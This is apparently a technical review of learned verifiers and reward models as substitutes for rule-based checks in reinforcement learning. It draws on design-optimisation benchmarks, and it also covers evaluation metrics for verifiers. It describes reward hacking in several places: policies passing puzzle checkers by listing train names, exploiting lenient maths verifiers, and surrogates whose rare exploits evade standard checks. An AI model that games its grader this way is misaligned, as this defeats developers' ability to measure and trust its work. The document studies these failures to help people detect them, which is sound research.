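Even partial smoothing could help, judging by experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) that planted errors in a rule. When the rule accepted every wrong answer that contained a trigger such as "python", training collapsed. At 80% acceptance, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as it did without the error. A surrogate that scores a bad pattern 0.5 where the rule would give it 1 might weaken the incentive in a similar way. However, a frozen surrogate gives the same output the same score every time, so its own mistakes are as consistent as the planted error was at 100%.

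Replacing a bad rule with a model can therefore help or hurt, and Aggarwal and colleagues saw both. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are mathematical objects and on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The table shows the policy's average score over several benchmarks. Before training, it was 13.3. The second column shows each verifier's agreement with people on the 168 disputed answers.

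| Verifier used as the reward | Agreement with people | Trained on mathematical objects | Trained on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule) | 6% | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| general-verifier (fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters) | 83% | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (general-purpose) | 95% | 31.8 | 30.5 |

The 6% figure makes the rule look worse than it is, because the disputed answers are all ones where it contradicted o3, and o3 was usually right. On DeepScaleR, the choice of verifier hardly mattered. On mathematical objects, GPT-OSS-120B was a much better reward than the rule, but training with general-verifier made the policy worse. General-verifier was the most accurate verifier in the static tests by Huang and colleagues, who used it successfully as a second check after a rule.

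Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage, but an error rate of 17% on disputed answers isn't necessarily slight. They don't report how general-verifier's scores changed during training, so we can't tell whether the policy exploited it. But the policy's scores on competition problems with numerical answers fell from 12.5 to 0.4 on one benchmark and from 10.2 to 1.2 on another. Noisy rewards alone would be unlikely to cause drops that large.

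### Policies exploit rules too

The opposite disagreement, in which the rule accepts a wrong output, can also grow with training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives every train's cars and direction, and the model must find a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives each listed train the right direction. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes this check even though it gives no general rule.

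Helff and colleagues built a stricter verifier that renames the trains and cars before checking, so that a real explanation still works but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one on each verifier. When the ordinary verifier was the reward, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter verifier was the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

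Helff and colleagues also found such lists in the answers of released models. GPT-5-nano passed the ordinary check but failed the stricter one on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on 4. The models that they believe were trained without verifiable rewards never did this. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the two training runs are better evidence of the cause than the comparison between released models.

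A surrogate trained on the ordinary verifier's verdicts wouldn't fix this. It would learn that lists of names pass if its training data contained them, and otherwise its score for them would be a guess.

The wrong answers that a rule accepts don't always become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of each of three small models on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. One version trained on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other on about 105 extra tests per problem. In the main experiment, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share stayed flat over 400 steps. On held-out problems, the model trained on the original tests finished 0.2 points behind the other, and Zhang ruled out a deficit of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

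*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of reinforcement learning with imperfect rules. In one, training tolerates false positives and any exploitation comes from the base model, while in the other, training amplifies them. The paper's title suggests that both suppression and amplification depend on whether errors are shared across prompts, which fits the two experiments well. Listing the trains by name is a trick that works on every puzzle, like the lone brace in maths. Zhang's false positives were ordinary bugs that passed a particular problem's tests. In the largest group of them, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single behaviour to reinforce. But Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a longer run might find tricks that these missed.

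### Deciding disagreements by blind review

A developer can't tell from the training logs whether the surrogate or the rule is right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. Someone has to take a sample of the outputs and judge directly whether each is correct.

Wan and colleagues compared a benchmark's rule with a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on about 1,000 attempts at computer tasks. The two disagreed on 71. A person reviewed all 71 without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the judge on 48, or 68%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. The blinding matters because a reviewer who knows that one verdict came from a program may trust it too much or too little.

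One reviewer is often not enough. Wan and colleagues also had an independent expert judge 278 deliberately difficult attempts whose labels had already been checked repeatedly. The expert agreed with only 81% of the labels. The protocol Aggarwal and colleagues used, with two reviewers for each case and an "I don't know" option, is safer as long as the developer also reports how many cases remain undecided.

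Reviewers also need written criteria for what counts as right. Zhang first did a blind check of 24 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, but 8 of the verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. A second check also failed, when evidence overturned 6 of 20 "wrong" labels. Zhang then classified all 2,821 such programs from the main experiment under written rules for each problem. The rules separated real bugs from other causes of failure, such as extra tests that reject correct code or use inputs the problem doesn't allow. As the rules became more complete, the share of real bugs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. A developer who trusted the extra tests would have counted about twice as many bugs as there were.

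Zhang also warns against blaming the tests when every model fails them. Five training runs can all adopt the same wrong convention, and the resulting failures look exactly like those caused by a broken test.

The developer should sample outputs from the current policy and record how often each direction of disagreement occurs. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs, both scorers accept 370, the surrogate alone accepts 150, and the rule alone accepts 30. Reviewers examine 50 of the 150 and find 20 correct, which suggests that about 60 of the 150 are correct. They also examine all 30 outputs that only the rule accepts and find 24 correct. If the two scorers are right wherever they agree, about 454 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. The surrogate's pass rate of 52% is then 6.6 points too high and the rule's pass rate of 40% is 5.4 points too low, so the surrogate's errors account for a little over half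 of the 12-point gap.

These proportions hold only for the policy that produced the outputs. In the maths experiment, someone reviewing the disagreements at iteration 300 would probably have sided with the fine-tuned verifier in most of them. By iteration 500, they would have found mostly braces and gibberish.

The calculation also assumes that the two scorers are right whenever they agree, which is least safe when one learned from the other. A surrogate trained on the ordinary train-puzzle verdicts could accept a list of names just as the verifier does, and reviewers who checked only disagreements would never see that list. They should therefore also check some of the outputs that both scorers accept.

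## What has design optimisation on fixed data shown about surrogates?

Engineers often have a file of past designs with measured scores but can score only a few new ones. In offline model-based optimisation, they look for a better design using only that file. They fit a surrogate to the recorded scores, then search for the design that the surrogate scores highest. They don't query the true function until the search is over. The designs may be proteins, robot bodies or superconducting materials.

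### Why climbing the surrogate goes wrong

The most common search is gradient ascent on the input. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, and each step changes the design x in the direction that raises the surrogate's score s fastest:

x_new = x + η · ∇s(x),

where η controls the step size. The surrogate's score is the true score plus an error, so its slope is the true slope plus the slope of the error, and each step climbs both. Near a true peak the true score levels off, and most of the remaining slope is error.

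Suppose a design is a single number x and its true score is 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2. The engineers have exact scores for designs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they fit the straight line s = 3x + 1/6. On the recorded designs, the line is within 0.17 of the true score and has a correlation of 0.996 with it. The search starts from the best recorded design, x = 1, and moves 0.1 per step.

| Steps | x | Surrogate's score | True score |
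|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 9.17 | 3 |
| 30 | 4 | 12.17 | 0 |

The first ten optimisation steps find a design better than any in the dataset, and the next twenty lose that improvement, yet the surrogate's score rises at the same rate throughout. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) points out that an ordinary surrogate gives no warning of overestimates, because it outputs a score with no measure of uncertainty.

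Keeping the search close to the recorded designs would prevent the collapse, but it would also prevent the improvement at x = 2. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) describe this conflict in *Design-Bench* as one of the field's core difficulties. Best-of-N has a more limited search because it can only choose among designs the base model produces. If the base model produced only designs between 0 and 1, no number of draws would reach x = 4.

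### Benchmarks with a computable true score

Design-Bench has eight tasks. Most of its datasets leave out the best known designs, so a method has to find designs better than any it has seen. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark reports the best true score among them.

Six of the tasks resemble a rule-based verifier, because a program can look up or compute the true score:

- **TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10** use lookup tables. They contain the measured binding strength of every DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters to a particular protein.
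- **Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper** use a physics simulator. The first two optimise the bodies of four-legged robots, and the third optimises the weights of a robot's controller.
- **NAS** trains an image classifier with the proposed architecture and measures its accuracy.

Scores on the simulated tasks can also change as abruptly as test suite results. On D'Kitty, a small change in the angle of one leg can sharply reduce the score.

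For the other two tasks, superconductors and drug molecules, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) scores the designs in place of laboratory tests. These results therefore show how one learned model drifts from another, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tried to remove the overestimates while training the surrogate. Each training step works as follows:

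1. Start from some recorded designs and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The end points are adversarial points, the designs that a search would find if it ran now.
2. Add α times the surrogate's average score on the adversarial points to the loss. Training then pushes these scores down, without anyone knowing the true ones.
3. Subtract α times the surrogate's average score on the recorded designs. Without this balancing term, the penalty could drag down the scores of ordinary designs too.
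4. Add the usual squared error on the recorded designs, and update the weights.

The full loss is

α · ( E_adversarial[s] − E_recorded[s] ) + ½ · E_recorded[(s − y)²],

where y is the recorded score. The next training step finds new adversarial points, because the surrogate has changed. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training applied the penalty.

The overestimates survive if α is too small, but if it is too large, the recorded designs outscore everything else and the search can't leave them. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically. They limit how far the average score of the adversarial points may exceed that of the recorded designs, and α rises while the difference is above the limit. With scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the limit was 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones.

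They also prove that, for a large enough α, the surrogate's average score on the points that ascent reaches is no higher than those points' average true score. The proof assumes that the true score can't change faster than some fixed rate, which is false for a pass/fail rule. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so the surrogate may still overrate individual designs.

The table compares conservative models (COMs) with plain gradient ascent on four tasks whose scores are computed. A score of 1 matches the best design in the full collection, including designs the benchmark withholds.

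| Task | Best recorded design | Ascent, best of 128 | COMs, best of 128 | Ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

On Ant, even the best of the 128 designs from plain gradient ascent was much worse than a design already in the dataset. On TF Bind 8, plain gradient ascent did slightly better than COMs, probably because the dataset contains half of all possible sequences, so the search can't move far from the data.

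COMs averaged 0.985 over seven tasks, and the next best method averaged 0.852. Most of that lead comes from Hopper, which later studies leave out because of a bug in the benchmark's implementation. Without Hopper, COMs would average 0.81 and the next best method 0.80.

The better argument for COMs is their stability. Plain ascent could reach a good score after a hand-picked number of steps, but further steps made its designs worse, while the quality of designs from COMs held steady. Engineers can't pick the right number of steps without access to the true score.

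*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) restricts the search and leaves the surrogate unchanged. A second network learns to distinguish proposed designs from recorded ones, and a penalty steers the search towards designs that this network scores as at least as typical as the average recorded design. The method works even when the surrogate cannot be retrained, but it would probably also keep the search in the one-variable example from reaching x = 2.

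### Ranking designs instead of predicting their scores

A surrogate that ranks all designs correctly gives its highest score to the true best design, even if its predicted scores are wrong. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested whether ranking accuracy predicts the outcome of a search better than squared error does. They trained five kinds of surrogate, including a plain one and a conservative objective model (COM), with eight random seeds each. They measured each surrogate's squared error on high-scoring designs excluded from the training data, then ran gradient ascent and recorded the best true score among 128 designs.

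Among these 40 surrogates, the ones with the lowest squared error off-distribution did not reliably produce the best designs. The rank correlation between low error and final design quality was 0.23 on D'Kitty and −0.24 on TF Bind 8. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.52, for a measure of how well the surrogates ranked designs.

That measure is the area under the precision-coverage curve. For a list of N designs, precision at k is the share of the true top k that also appear in the surrogate's top k, and coverage at k is k/N. The curve plots precision against coverage for every k from 1 to N, with straight lines between the points.

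Take five designs, A to E, with true scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A surrogate scores the first four exactly right but gives E, the worst, a score of 0.95.

| k | Surrogate's top k | True top k | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | A | 0 |
| 2 | E, A | A, B | 0.50 |
| 3 | E, A, B | A, B, C | 0.67 |
| 4 | E, A, B, C | A, B, C, D | 0.75 |
| 5 | all | all | 1 |

Each of the four segments is 0.2 wide, and their average heights are 0.25, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.88, so the area is about 0.48. A perfect ranking would give an area of 0.8, and random rankings would average 0.48. For long lists, these values approach 1 and 0.5. The surrogate's mean squared error is only 0.14, yet it ranks the worst design first. A surrogate that added 5 to every true score would have a mean squared error of 25, but it would still rank the best design first and have a perfect area.

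The area gives every k the same weight, so it still isn't quite the right measure for an optimiser. A surrogate that ranked the designs A, E, D, C, B would score 0.52, barely more than the one above, even though it picks the best design.

The evidence for this measure is also weaker than the two headline correlations suggest. In a wider comparison by Tan and colleagues, the correlation was 0.50 on D'Kitty and 0.52 on TF Bind 8, but only 0.26 on Ant, 0.10 on superconductors and −0.09 on TF Bind 10. It was higher than the correlation for squared error on all five tasks, but the last three values are too low to be of much use. The 40 surrogates are eight similar versions of each of five methods, so the correlations partly reflect differences between methods. Two of the methods had squared errors above 70,000 on D'Kitty, while the other three had errors below 0.5. Those two probably gave their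 scores on a different scale, which increases squared error without affecting the search.

The test designs were also all good, so neither measure could show whether the surrogate overrates bad designs. On Ant, two of the methods ranked the held-out designs worse than chance, with areas of 0.44 and 0.35, but their searches still reached about 0.9.

Tan and colleagues then trained surrogates with losses that reward putting designs in the correct order. Their best version had the best average rank of 22 methods and scored 0.949 on Ant, compared with 0.273 for the plain ascent baseline. But the new loss explains little of that difference. Their system still scored 0.933 with ordinary squared error, and switching the baseline to the ranking loss raised its score only to 0.280. The training and search settings must account for most of the gap. One likely reason is that their search moves each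 design variable only a short distance, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation in total.

### What a fixed dataset can guarantee

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, derive a bound on the error that matters most to a search, which is the probability that the surrogate fails to rank a near-optimal design above a clearly worse one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

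error ≤ T + 2C + 3√( log(1/δ) / 2m ) + Δ.

- **T** is the share of training pairs that the surrogate puts in the wrong order.
- **C** measures how flexible the surrogate is. A more flexible model can fit accidents in the data.
- **The square root** allows for the luck of a finite sample of size m. With the 25,009 designs of the Ant task and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.02.
- **Δ** is the distribution shift, the largest difference that any surrogate of this type could show between its error on training pairs and its error on the pairs that matter.

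Training reduces T, and more data reduces the next two terms. But adding more designs of the same kind doesn't change Δ, so Δ dominates once the dataset is large. For a smooth version of the ranking loss, Lyu and colleagues show that Δ is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the training designs and the designs that matter. This is the average distance the training designs would have to move to match the designs that matter. The constant is larger if the loss can change quickly between similar designs, as it must when a surrogate separates near-copies of a program.

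When the near-optimal designs are far from all the recorded ones, the bound stays large even after perfect training. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation in this case. They trained three surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for a two-variable test function, and all three made more ranking errors as the test included designs farther from the training data.

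An upper bound can't establish such a limit by itself, since the real error may be far below it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review stronger results by Balkanski and Singer. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A surrogate can learn these functions accurately on average, and an algorithm that can query them easily finds the minimum. But no algorithm that sees only a reasonable number of random samples can guarantee a solution whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. This is because the position of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples almost never reveal the crucial part of that grouping.

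These are worst cases, and Qian and colleagues also show when a search can succeed. The surrogate needs to be accurate only on the designs that the search evaluates. Suppose a greedy search builds a set of ten items by adding the best one at each step, and each item helps less as the set grows. With exact scores, the search is guaranteed to reach at least 65% of the best possible score. By their formula, the guarantee falls to 59% if the surrogate is within 1% of the true score on every set the search evaluates, and to 30% if it is within 10%.

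Nobody knows what path the search will take until the surrogate exists. The adversarial points in COMs are one way around this problem, because they follow the path while the surrogate is still being trained.

Gradient ascent depends on accurate slopes along its path, and accurate scores don't guarantee them. An error of 0.01 · sin(1000x) never changes a score by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 10.

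### What carries over to training a policy

A policy that improves also moves away from the outputs on which developers checked the surrogate, so Δ grows during training. The argument for checking how a surrogate ranks outputs also applies to reward models. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, and DeepSeek-R1's advantages stay the same if every score rises by 5. However, these methods compare answers to the same prompt. A design task has only one objective, so the benchmarks don't test whether a surrogate can rank the answers to each of thousands of prompts.

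Input gradients mostly don't carry over. Reinforcement learning on text or code doesn't follow the surrogate's slope with respect to the output. It reinforces outputs that the policy has already sampled, so it can't directly construct the tiny adversarial changes that gradient ascent finds. (Image generators trained through a differentiable surrogate, as in TDM-R1, are an exception.)

Using only the surrogate's scores gives less protection than it seems to. The REINFORCE baseline in Design-Bench adjusts a distribution over designs using only these scores, much as policy training does. Its best of 128 designs scored 0.266 on Ant and 0.562 on D'Kitty, far below the best recorded designs. It had no pretrained model or KL penalty to limit how far the distribution moved, so it is only loosely comparable to language model training.

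Design optimisation also needs only one good design at the end. Engineers can test 128 candidates and keep the best, so a few exploits do little harm. A policy has no such final selection, and training may make an exploit more common. The medians in the COMs table are therefore a better guide to policy training than the best scores, and they are less favourable. On Ant, the median COMs design was worse than the best recorded design.

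The largest difference is that optimisation on fixed data cannot collect new labels. Obeed and Jian (2026), in *Learning While Searching*, studied design problems where the search can still call the simulator. When they corrected the surrogate only at the latest simulated design, following its slope reduced the true error on 47% of steps, no better than chance. When they also retrained it regularly on all the results so far, following its slope reduced the true error on 92% of steps in one test problem and 79% in another.

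A developer who still has the rule-based verifier can collect its results during policy training. The limits on offline methods apply in full only where nobody can run the verifier, as with CodeScaler's 44,000 problems that have no tests.

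## Which tests made before training predict how a surrogate behaves in training?

Before training, a developer usually has some held-out outputs scored by both the surrogate and the rule, and must use them to decide whether the surrogate is good enough. The table lists six common checks. The last column shows their results for the surrogate with rare exploits from the earlier worked example. That surrogate matches a pass/fail rule except on 0.1% of outputs, which fail the rule but get a score of 2 from the surrogate.

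| Check | What it measures | Outputs that count most | Result with 0.1% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the rule's, or share of pairs in the right order | The most common kinds | 99.9% |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two scores follow a straight line | Those far from the average | 0.992 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Pearson correlation between the two rankings | All ranks equally | 0.996 |
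| Best-of-N gain | Rise in the pass rate when the surrogate picks one of N | The top pick for each prompt | +49 points at N = 8 |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random pass outscores a random failure | All pass–failure pairs equally | 0.998 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between score and pass rate, over groups of outputs with similar scores | Those with the most common scores | 0.001 (scores capped at 1) |

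This surrogate does very well on all six checks, yet a policy optimised hard against it produces almost only failures. A larger sample wouldn't change its scores, which are the exact values for the whole distribution. The checks can only reveal errors that are already common. Real surrogates have many such errors, so the checks might still separate good surrogates from bad ones.

### Two verifiers with the same best-of-N gain

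SWE-RM, a coding surrogate that Shum and colleagues trained on test results, provides the clearest case against relying on best-of-N alone. The final version was trained on about 100,000 attempts at software issues. It reads a whole attempt, usually more than 32,000 tokens, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the attempt resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

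Two early versions, A and B, each learned from 20,000 attempts. When they chose among several attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, A raised the share resolved by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. When they provided the reward for reinforcement learning, the policy trained on A improved smoothly, but training on B became unstable and collapsed.

Other checks did distinguish A from B. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-N depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all the scores. In their training runs, the policy made 16 attempts at each issue, and a surrogate that ranks the best one first can still rank the other 15 in the wrong order.

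That is plausible, but it rests on two verifiers with one training curve each. A had both better AUC and better calibration, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The training data differed too. A learned from two successes for every failure, taken from several agents and several collections of issues. B learned from one success for every four failures, all from one collection and from a different model than the policy. A third surrogate, trained on only 5,000 attempts, was also a bad reward, but it had both poor calibration and low AUC. The policy trained on it resolved 12.0% of issues on another benchmark, SWE-bench Live, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained on the final SWE-RM and 20.0% for the one trained on the tests themselves.

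(SWE-RM's 3-point advantage over test results on SWE-bench Verified, 54.8% against 51.8%, came from adding its score to the test result. Used alone, it did about as well as the tests on the other benchmarks.)

When a surrogate was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, drawing more attempts could make the one it selected worse. Drawing more generally helped above 20,000 examples, but best-of-N results hardly improved beyond about 25,000. Calibration and the separation between passes and failures were still better at 100,000, and the calibration error at 500 examples was 0.481, seven times the error at 100,000. Best-of-N results may therefore level off while a surrogate is still improving, although Shum and colleagues didn't train a policy with the surrogate from each data size to see whether the later improvements matter.

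Similar AUCs don't guarantee similar best-of-N results either. On attempts by one agent, SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.783 and an older surrogate, the SWE-Gym verifier, had 0.776. When each chose from 32 attempts, SWE-RM's choices resolved 62.0% of issues and the older surrogate's resolved 51.2%, slightly less than the 51.6% from a single attempt. The difference may be partly because the older surrogate can read only 32,000 tokens.

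### How AUC and calibration can mislead

Shum and colleagues computed AUC and calibration error over attempts at all 500 issues together. If half the issues were easy, with 90% of attempts passing, and half were hard, with 10% passing, a surrogate that scores attempts only by how hard the issue is could give 0.9 to every attempt at an easy issue and 0.1 to every attempt at a hard one. Its calibration error would be zero. Its AUC would be 0.90, well above SWE-RM's, because most passes would come from easy issues and most failures from hard ones.

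A surrogate that gives all 16 attempts at an issue the same score would be useless as a reward, because every advantage would be zero. Measuring the best-of-N gain would expose the problem, since that gain would also be zero. Computing the AUC separately for each issue and averaging the results would expose it too.

The surrogate in the same example is perfectly calibrated but gives no policy update. This contradicts part of the theory behind SWE-RM, in which Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated surrogate gives, on average, the same update as true correctness labels would.

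Bad calibration can also be harmless. A surrogate that gives every pass 0.6 and every failure 0.4 has a calibration error of 0.4, nearly as high as that of the surrogate trained on 500 examples. But SWE-RM's training, like DeepSeek-R1's, standardises scores within each group of attempts, which turns these scores into the same advantages the tests would give. Calibration errors matter in this kind of training only if they change the order of attempts at the same issue or the relative distances between their scores.

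### Which reward errors hurt

Pairwise accuracy treats all misordered pairs as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors actually affect policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their simplest setting, each output y has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and training changes that logit at the rate

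π(y) · (s(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, s(y) is its surrogate score and V is the policy's average surrogate score. An output gains ground quickly if it is already common and scores above average. The categories of error follow from this:

- An error on an output that still scores below average is usually harmless, since the output loses probability anyway. The exception is an output that is really among the best.
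- An error on an output that the policy almost never produces is harmless for a while.
- Scoring a bad output above the best one is harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking.
- Giving a middling score to a bad but common output is also harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it.
- Giving a low score to a mediocre output can help.

One of their simulations shows how the last kind works. The policy starts with a probability of 5% on the best output (true reward 1), 50% on a mediocre one (0.8) and 45% on bad ones (−1), so the average reward is 0. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.9. The rates become 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, and the policy moves directly to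 the best output.

A pass/fail rule has no mediocre outputs, so this kind of helpful error can't occur with one. The corresponding harm can still occur if a surrogate gives 0.8 to a common program that fails, because that program then has the same effect as a mediocre output.

Shang and colleagues prove the claim about rare outputs only for a fixed length of training. The initial probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the claim is consistent with the worked example, in which exploits that made up 0.1% of outputs eventually took over.

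The categories suggest that developers should report false positives separately from false negatives. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) notes that overgenerous rewards account for most cases in a published list of reward-hacking examples.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome of training

Shang and colleagues also used the categories to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not penalize a misordering if the worse outputs all score below the average of the policy's own samples. To test it, they trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. They computed accuracy on the training prompts and on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark for reward models. Their published results for each reward model give the following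 rank correlations between accuracy and improvement.

| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

With only 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the −0.89 correlation is that strong. For that policy, reward models with better benchmark scores reliably gave worse results. Harm-aware accuracy looks like a modest improvement, but the evidence for it is weak.

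A single number for each surrogate can't predict whether it is safe to optimise, because that also depends on the policy. Two reward models had nearly the same accuracy on the training prompts, 82.8% and 82.6%. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on them, the true score fell by 1.945 with the first and rose by 0.390 with the second. But the first also gave OLMo-2-1B the largest improvement of all 13 reward models.

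Accuracy is a better predictor when the surrogates differ more in quality. The 13 reward models were all fairly accurate on the training prompts, between 78% and 86%. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) created a wider range by flipping different shares of the training labels for ten reward models. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. So you can probably identify a bad surrogate by its accuracy, but you can't use accuracy to choose among several decent ones.

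How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the outputs and prompts used to measure it. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs of a top-ranked answer and a middling one. For best-of-N, pairs of a middling answer and a poor one worked better, presumably because best-of-N optimises less strongly. Accuracy on coding prompts correlated at 0.72 with best-of-N results on coding prompts, but only at 0.24 with results on maths.

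*RewardBench 2* reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-N performance, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) suggests looking at a reward model's weakest results instead of its average, because training can exploit a weakness in any domain.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds for testing reward models on the policy's own outputs, since training applies the reward only to those outputs. Wen and colleagues tried this and found no consistent benefit. The two are compatible, because we can learn little from samples taken before training about what the policy will produce later.

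### Predicting best-of-N from ranks

Best-of-N uses only the order of the surrogate's scores, so cubing every score would not change which response it picks. Cubing would change the Pearson correlation, however, so that correlation can't be the right predictor of the result.

Reddy and Karmakar replaced it with a Gaussian copula. This means assuming that the two rankings are related in the way that the rankings of two jointly normal variables would be, whatever the distributions of the scores themselves. They prove that the best-of-N result then depends only on the copula's correlation ρ_c and on the distribution of the rule's scores. The prediction takes four steps:

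1. Measure the rank correlation and convert it to ρ_c. For Spearman's coefficient ρ_S, the standard conversion is ρ_c = 2 sin(πρ_S/6).
2. Draw N pairs of normal numbers with correlation ρ_c. The first number in each pair stands for the surrogate's score and the second for the rule's.
3. Take the pair with the highest first number, and convert its second number to the rule score at the same percentile in the real data.
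4. Repeat many times and average.

On the 21 coding problems, the rank-based copula prediction came within about 4 percentage points for language-model judges, while the prediction from the Pearson correlation was off by 79 points. On the synthetic programs, the copula prediction was off by 14 points, and its improvement over Pearson could have been chance.

A more serious limitation is that the method can never predict overoptimisation. In a Gaussian copula with positive ρ_c, a higher surrogate rank always means a higher expected rule score, so the predicted curve rises with N. For the surrogate with 0.1% exploits, the method would predict a pass rate of nearly 100% at 1,000 draws, but the real rate is 37%.

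Recalibrating a surrogate with an increasing function can't improve best-of-N, because it doesn't change how the surrogate ranks outputs. Reddy and Karmakar fitted such a function from a judge's scores to the test results on half the problems. On the other half, it reduced the average error by 30%. But the judge had been too harsh on average, so the correction mostly raised scores, including those that were already far too high. On the most overrated programs, which are the kind that optimisation favours, the average overestimate grew from 0.52 to 0.76. A developer who checked only the average error would have missed this increase.

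If the rule is available, a developer can measure how well the surrogate picks the best of N outputs as N grows, instead of predicting it. The developer scores one pool of outputs per prompt with both the surrogate and the rule, then uses random subsets of the pool to calculate the result at every smaller N. Reddy and Karmakar measured two judges on two benchmarks this way for tens of dollars. On MBPP, the weaker judge's selections achieved 84% of the score of execution-based selection at N = 2 and 73% at N = 32. The stronger judge's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

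### How far a correlation can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking so that a proxy can count as hacked only if it correlates positively with the true reward under a reference policy. In all five environments they studied, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a chat model, the proxy met this condition, yet optimising it without regularisation made the true reward much worse. The chat model's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. These results show that a positive correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking, but they don't show how often hacking occurs despite one, because most of the environments were already known examples of it.

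A stronger correlation does offer some protection, and their bound, given earlier, tells us how much. Let z be the gain in the surrogate's score, in standard deviations under the reference policy. The bound guarantees some improvement in the true score only while

χ² < z² / (1 − ρ²),

where χ² measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference. For best-of-N, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). If the surrogate's scores are normally distributed, we can put in the expected maximum of N draws for z and solve for the correlation that a developer would need.

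| Draws | 8 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation needed to guarantee an improvement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

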